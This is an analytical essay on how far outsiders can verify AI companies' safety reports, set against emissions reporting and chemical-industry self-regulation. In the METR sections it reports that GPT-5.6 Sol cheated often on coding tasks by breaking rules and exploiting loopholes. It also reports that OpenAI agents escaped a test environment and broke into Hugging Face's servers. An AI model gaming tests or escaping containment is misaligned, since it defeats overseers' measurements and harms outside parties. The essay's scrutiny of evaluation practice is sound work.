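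In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed its lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which is more serious because it can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk small in every case. It then relaxed the deadline it had missed, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

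The policy did impose some costs while the old rules were in force. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards it had promised for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic described the costs as "reasonable". The exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the security standard took effect the same month, which made the promise somewhat easier to keep.

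Anthropic also kept a smaller promise in February 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required one. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. The report took staff time, but the company's account does not mention any delay. The admission matters more, because it gives readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's conclusion.

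The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This may have been the company's most expensive stand. The limits it defended were what remained of a broader ban on military uses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all once had such bans and reversed them between 2024 and 2026.

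Companies would find it harder to pause frontier development than to give up a single contract. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these statements all depend on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. No company promised to go first, so the endorsements don't commit any of them to slowing down until its rivals agree. The proposals also don't define what would start or end a pause.

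Anthropic's policy allows it to pause alone whenever it chooses, but outsiders could not hold it to a pause outside the two situations the policy covers.

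## What outsiders can check in a safety report

To judge whether a company kept a promise or reported a result fairly, readers need evidence that the company does not fully control. Emissions reports usually come with more of this evidence than safety reports do, but safety evaluators are freer than accountants to disagree in public.

| Feature | Emissions report | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent | None |
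| Required second figure | Yes, for purchased energy | None |
| Physical record | Meters, fuel purchases and power bills | Test logs, which the developer keeps |
| Outside reviewer | Accounting firm, usually for limited assurance | Evaluators at some developers, on negotiated terms |
| Reviewer's right to publish | A standard letter, which the company releases | Some evaluators publish their own findings, subject to redaction |
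| Legal penalty | Up to $500,000 a year in California | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or 3% of worldwide revenue in the EU |

The second row matters most. The Guardian and the Kairos Fellowship could criticize market-based totals because the companies also published location-based totals or the data behind them. A developer writing a system card has no similar duty. It could run a hacking test with several prompts, tools and time limits, then publish one result. That result would be accurate, but readers would not know that another setup had produced a score twice as high.

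The emissions rule is also limited, because it covers only purchased energy. A company that estimates the emissions from making its servers can therefore publish a single number without showing how the estimate would change under other assumptions.

Before anyone could require a second figure for safety, there would have to be an agreed way to calculate it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Even a good score on a behavioral test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Electricity meters can be faulty, but not in this way. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it.

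A utility has its own record of the electricity it sold to a data center, while a developer may hold the only copy of its test logs. But outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, while nobody can go back and meter last year's electricity. Such tests are less useful for judging unreleased models or models without their safeguards, because the public has access to neither.

### One model, two very different results

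In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the method. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated its "time horizon". A time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours.

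OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's test by breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR does not consider its test reliable at that length, so the higher number is a poor estimate of what the model can do, but the difference shows how much a scoring rule can affect a result.

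A system card could accurately report different success rates for the same results, depending on how it counts cheating. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20, its success rate is 50% when cheating counts as failure, 80% when it counts as success, and 71% when those 30 tasks are left out.

Readers also can't assume that a company would prefer a lower score, as they can assume it would prefer lower emissions. A low score makes a model look less dangerous, but a high score makes it look more useful to customers.

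METR published the results of both scoring rules, though no standard required it to. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. They allowed METR to report that it had detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. This counts in OpenAI's favor, but an evaluation that needs the developer's approval still depends on the developer's willingness to allow unfavorable findings to be published.

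### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

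Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and test results. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. AI companies, by contrast, pay the accountants who review their emissions.

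METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One measure gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR reported that range, so readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it. METR disclosed the redactions and could still share its main conclusions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers.

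Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions. In a December 4 letter to Byrne, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the material, but that reason is weaker when applied to a parliamentary committee, which can take evidence in private.

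Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR study of four companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR stated that, except where noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because METR discloses how much the redactions matter, readers can trust one report more than another.

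### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating AI research. METR prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that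 saying "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public wording was accurate if its central estimate was right, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private, which was relevant to its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

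No outsider could have found this gap by reading the public report, because the less favorable wording was in a document that Anthropic did not publish. Readers learned of it only because Anthropic let METR see both versions and publish its disagreement. An accountant's review letter offers little opportunity for this kind of criticism, because it covers only whether the company calculated its figures properly.

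### OpenAI's pilot program

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

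Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people would examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control or the training of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which are meant to detect problems such as deception. The Transluce project comes closest to making up for the lack of a second figure, because its staff will not just check the scores but also judge whether the tests OpenAI chose are informative.

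NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about access. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, but the accord commits companies to less than Altman had promised, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention his promise.

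A dispute about scope began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo's announcement had described work across training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of models. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterization.

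Apollo acknowledged from the start that its access would be "scoped", so OpenAI may be reading the agreement correctly. Outsiders would need to see the agreement to decide. Apollo did secure the right, which it considers essential, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, if Apollo reported no sign of subversion, the result could look reassuring even if Apollo had seen only a small part of the training.

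### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts of the dispute.

According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe what the researchers had done.

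Korbak said he was told that OpenAI fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

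The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that opens its records to outsiders needs rules on what employees may share, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But OpenAI's account is hard to assess without knowing which rule the researchers broke or what information they shared.

The researchers also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI's terms for the November pilot include a section on discussions with employees, and clear permission to speak would help.

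California's SB 53 offers only partial protection. It bars developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the responsible people inside the company. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess each new frontier model for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

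The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An invented test score would probably break this rule. A developer that reported only its most reassuring result might also break it if the omission were serious enough, but that would be much harder to prove. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information from published documents. They must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could read it later.

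New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining them in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

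The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must send regulators a detailed report on each of its riskiest models. It must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta must still obey the Act but refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

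The code comes closer than the American laws to requiring an outside review, but its reports go mainly to regulators, and the public may get only a summary. None of these laws requires a developer to publish results from a second, less favorable testing method, as the GHG Protocol does for electricity.

### What the companies lobbied for

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

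Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to let companies satisfy state requirements by following the EU code or making a safety agreement with a federal agency. A reasonable argument for this is that meeting several sets of rules takes staff time that could go to testing. But a federal agreement might give the public less information than a state law does.

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

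The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied against the bill, and Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to cut the fines by 90% and bring the text closer to California's law. A political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

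## Whether emissions reporting predicts safety reporting

Readers may judge a company's safety reporting by how it reports its environmental impact. Someone who learns that Amazon puts its largest emissions figure in a footnote may wonder what Amazon leaves out of its safety reports, while someone who sees that Google publishes its data centers' water use by location may trust Google's safety tests a little more.

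Nobody seems to have tested whether AI companies' emissions reporting predicts their safety reporting. The nearest published comparison is *Safetywashing*, an online essay modeled on the idea of greenwashing, which means misleading people into thinking a company or product is good for the environment. The essay's opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise. But the essay only compares greenwashing with safetywashing, and a company could do one without the other.

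Written out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company's emissions report makes its record look better than a fuller account would.
2. The cause lies in the company's own executives, incentives or habits, and not just in the rules of carbon accounting.
3. The same executives, incentives or habits shape its safety reports.
4. Therefore, its safety reports probably make its models look safer than a fuller account would.

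Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all published environmental figures that fit the opening premise to different degrees. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had published no emissions inventory by August 2026, so the argument about them has to start from the missing report. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the cause lies in the company and whether the same cause affects its safety reports.

### Shared executives and competitive pressure

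The same chief executive, board and legal department answer for everything a company publishes. Staff learn what these people will approve, and a company that is used to highlighting the lower of two emissions totals may also highlight the better of two safety test scores.

Competition also affects both climate and safety commitments. A researcher who worked on the NewClimate Institute's assessment of technology companies' climate plans, quoted in Gulf Times, saw no sign that the companies would accept decisions that "constrain the growth of the business model" unless regulators forced them to. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, describes similar pressure on safety. He says that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies have backed away from earlier commitments.

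But both comments are about what companies do, not how accurately they report it. A company could miss its climate goal, drop its promise to pause and describe both truthfully. Competition gives a company a reason to mislead only if it would lose something by telling the truth, such as customers, investors or building permits.

The inference also depends on the same company reporting badly in both areas, and xAI is the clearest example. Its parent, SpaceX, left emissions out of its stock market prospectus, and xAI released Grok 4 without a system card.

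### Reasons to doubt the link

Different people produce a company's emissions and safety reports. A sustainability department collects electricity bills and supplier estimates, while researchers decide how rigorously to test a model. The two groups may never meet, and a careless or overly optimistic manager in one has little effect on the other.

Emissions disclosures may also reflect the accounting rules more than the companies themselves. In a statement from Carbon Market Watch (2025), its carbon market expert Benja Faecks blames the technology companies' weak targets on "outdated emissions accounting rules that distort reality" and asks standard setters to impose stricter ones. If the rules let every company report a low total, a low total is little evidence of any one company's character. This defense is weaker for Amazon and Meta, which have lobbied to shape those rules.

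Another objection is that the companies are unlikely to be deceiving anyone, because they disclose the gap between their two emissions totals. The GHG Protocol requires that disclosure, however, so it doesn't show that they would volunteer a second figure in a system card.

Elon Musk was chief executive of both Tesla and SpaceX, so the two companies are a good test of how much disclosure depends on the person in charge. Raimonde and Maxwell describe how Tesla, when it went public in 2010, discussed "environmental concerns" about gasoline cars and welcomed regulations that pushed companies to cut carbon. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus hardly mentioned the environment, although the company revised it to list water scarcity as a business risk. Tesla was selling a way to reduce emissions, while SpaceX was bringing gas turbines to its data centers, so their commercial interests explain the difference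 better than Musk's character does.

Investor pressure for climate goals has also weakened. Funds focused on environmental or social themes attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta set their climate goals while large investors were asking for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew large after many of those investors had stopped. The lack of pressure could therefore explain the two companies' missing inventories, whether or not they are honest.

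Emissions reports are probably a worse guide to a company's safety practices than its statements about safety, which are more closely related to those practices but can still be unreliable. The Future of Life Institute calls such statements "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", pointing to differences between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say and how their companies behave commercially and politically. It also found that Meta had a reasonable written policy on whistleblowers but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

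### How much one practice can prove

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Evidence supports a belief if it is more common when the belief is true than when it is false. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 report their emissions reliably and 100 do not, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being unreliable. If 90 of the unreliable companies and 80 of the reliable ones lead with the lower of their two emissions totals, then 90 of the 170 companies that do so are unreliable. Seeing a company do this therefore raises the probability that it is unreliable from 50% to only 53%.

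Now suppose that 20 of the unreliable companies have a written plan to withhold a figure for fear of bad publicity, compared with five of the reliable ones. Of these 25 companies, 20 are unreliable, so finding such a plan raises the probability to 80%. The general formula is:

new probability = (starting probability × share of unreliable companies with the practice) ÷ (share of all companies with the practice)

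| Invented example | Unreliable companies that do it | Reliable companies that do it | Probability of unreliability if a company does it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading with the lower total | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Planning to withhold a figure | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

The last column shows that avoiding a common practice can reveal more about a company than following it. In the example, leading with the lower total raises the probability by three percentage points, but declining to do so lowers it by 17. This is why Microsoft's decision to stop counting short-term certificates is more informative than the other companies' ordinary use of certificates.

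The companies have many flattering practices, but these are rarely independent, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent practices would be. Ten independent practices, each as common as the one in the example, would raise the probability to about 76%. But Google's choice of market-based accounting lowers both the total it uses for operational emissions and the emissions it reports for a Gemini prompt, so counting these as two pieces of evidence mostly counts the same decision twice.

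The 80% figure also applies only to emissions reporting. Suppose that 60% of the companies that are unreliable on emissions are also unreliable on safety, compared with 40% of those that are reliable on emissions. A company with an 80% chance of being unreliable on emissions would then have a 56% chance of being unreliable on safety (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). For a company that follows the common practice, the chance would be about 51%, which is hardly different from the chance we would assign if we knew nothing about its emissions reporting.

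This calculation assumes that the evidence affects the safety estimate only through what it suggests about emissions. That may not be true of Amazon's 2022 memo on water use. If executives follow its advice not to publish whenever information is embarrassing, the memo is more direct evidence about their safety reports. If it came from one team worried about one campaign, the lower estimate is more accurate.

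Nearly every company that can choose between two emissions totals promotes the lower one, so companies that can choose between two ways of testing a model will probably be tempted to promote the more reassuring result. Because the practice is so common, it can't help a reader decide whether to trust Google's or Meta's reporting more, but it is a good reason to be more cautious about voluntary reporting in general, including from developers that have never published an emissions report.

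### Energy and risk disclosure for the same models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for comparing emissions reporting with safety reporting. It is the latest edition of an index that measures what AI developers disclose about their flagship models, and it covers 13 developers and 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and then resolved their disagreements.

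Nine indicators cover the computing used to build the model, including three on the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. Five others cover which risks the developer considered, whether it tested for them before release and published the results, whether outsiders could reproduce the tests, and who outside the company took part.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists ten companies that disclosed none of the environmental information it covers, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer, a company that makes AI for businesses. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of emissions by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method.

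The table lists each company's emissions reporting, the scores from Wan and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grade for sharing information. That grade is the part of the institute's Safety Index closest to reporting.

| Company | Full emissions inventory | Computing indicators met | Risk indicators met | Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None as of August 2026 | 0% | 60% | B+ |
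| OpenAI | None as of August 2026 | 0% | 60% | B- |
| Google | Yes | 11% | 20% | B- |
| Amazon | Yes | 11% | 40% | Not rated |
| Meta | Yes | 22% | 20% | D+ |
| xAI | None as of August 2026 | 11% | 0% | D |
| Microsoft | Yes | Declined to take part | Declined to take part | Not rated |

The rankings for computing disclosure and risk disclosure do not agree. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the least about computing and the most about risk, while Meta did nearly the reverse. The two methods of scoring safety disclosure agree more closely, since both put Anthropic at or near the top and xAI at the bottom.

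Across all 13 developers, the correlation between the computing and risk scores is 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The apparent moderate support for the inference depends on IBM and Writer, which met every computing indicator. Without them, the correlation is about zero. Among Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it is -0.9, meaning that higher computing scores went with lower risk scores.

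Five companies are too few for that last figure to show that openness about energy predicts secrecy about risk. Randomly shuffling their five risk scores would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. Adding xAI weakens the correlation to -0.7. Each score also rests on very few indicators, so a single extra disclosure would raise a company's risk score by 20 percentage points.

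The overall Safety Index scores have the same problem. Of the five graded companies in the table, only Google and Meta publish full emissions inventories. If emissions reporting reliably predicted safety scores, they would rank first and second, but they rank third and fourth, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of xAI. Two companies ranked at random would do this badly or worse 40% of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten, so no result from these five companies could have shown whether the prediction is reliable.

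The comparison also depends on the kind of environmental reporting used. Google publishes a detailed inventory for the whole company, but it met none of the three environmental indicators because those indicators concern the training of one model. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and may not have all the data. However, Wan and colleagues gave credit to developers that said they lacked a figure and named the company that had it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned a point this way, although doing so would have required no measurements.

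Amazon's leaked memo is the strongest evidence that any of these companies deliberately withheld environmental information. If Amazon treated safety information the same way, it should have disclosed unusually little about risk, but it met 40% of the risk indicators, twice as many as Google or Meta. This counts somewhat against using emissions reporting to predict safety reporting, though the index measures only whether a company discloses information, not whether the information is accurate.

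How much a company discloses also changes too quickly to be a fixed trait. Meta's overall score fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, even though it kept publishing its emissions every year. The 2025 edition used stricter criteria and 55 new indicators, which explains some of the fall, but Amazon faced the same changes and lost only two points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published energy and emissions figures for its model in 2024 and stopped in 2025, yet it still met 60% of the risk indicators.

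Some companies disclosed more because researchers asked them to. When Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the transparency index, 8 of 13 disclosed their security measures, partly because the index prompted new disclosures. Developers' scores rose by an average of almost ten points after they saw their initial results and could respond. The two studies cover different companies, but their results suggest that outside requests can quickly change what a company reveals.

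Wan and colleagues offer another interpretation of the differences, which supports the inference. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 in the same industry and under similar pressures, so they conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much each company chooses to prioritize it. They are probably right about such extreme cases, but a company can be open about a model and still not publish its safety plans. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet it was one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's December 2025 list of published safety frameworks.

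The index better supports the weaker claim about voluntary reporting in general. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, although overlap can inflate scores. One would expect this difference between capability and risk reporting when companies choose what to publish, because good results help sell a model, while risk results can help someone sue its developer.

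### Pollution and accidents in the chemical industry

Researchers have much better data on voluntary programs in the chemical industry. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

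The program resembled an AI safety framework in some important ways. Each company set its own targets, and the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the program worked, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

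King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic emissions that US law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

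Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. This is a reason to be wary of treating a public commitment as a sign of good conduct. A dirtier company has more to gain from membership, because the program offers practical advice and some protection from criticism. King and Lenox describe such a program as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Safety frameworks could have the same effect now that most leading developers publish one.

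Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. But when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test uses only companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming membership made companies worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

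King and Lenox also mention that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. Openness can likewise make an AI company look worse than its rivals. OpenAI was open about its testing schedule and drew criticism that less open rivals avoided.

Later studies tried harder to separate the program's effects from differences in the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on a plant's pollution. One example is the characteristics of the company's other plants. They found that membership made pollution worse.

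The same two economists also studied accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Their instrumental variable was the regulatory pressure companies faced over pollution, which made companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. In this case, they found that membership reduced accidents.

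Together, the two studies come closest to testing whether a company's record on one subject predicts its record on another. The same program, in the same industry and over the same years, led to more pollution but fewer accidents, so judging its effect on safety by its effect on pollution would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Companies may have taken the accident rules more seriously because an explosion destroys their own plant and injures their own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, because they bear little of the harm from their carbon emissions but could lose their business if one of their models caused a disaster. The comparison is weaker for slow or widely spread harms that are hard to trace to one developer. These studies measured what companies did, so they are only indirect evidence about whether companies report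 honestly.

### Outside enforcement

Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring independent certification of every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says successful programs face pressure from activists or the threat of government regulation, and use clear, impartial evaluations, often by third parties. King adds that a federal report said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

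King and Lenox contrast the original program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees considers highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, they competed less, and the institute could rely on a government regulator to act. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely, which makes the nuclear example harder to copy.

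King and Lenox suggest from this comparison that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". These outsiders should be independent enough to be fair and informed enough to tell good companies from bad ones. An accountant who reviews emissions meets part of this description but normally checks only the calculations. METR's staff at Anthropic know more about the company's models but cannot impose penalties, although they can damage its reputation by publishing what they find.

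King and Lenox could do their research only because US law had required thousands of plants to report their emissions in the same way for years. They write that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". AI safety currently has no common measure of harm, so nobody can yet repeat the chemical industry studies on AI companies.
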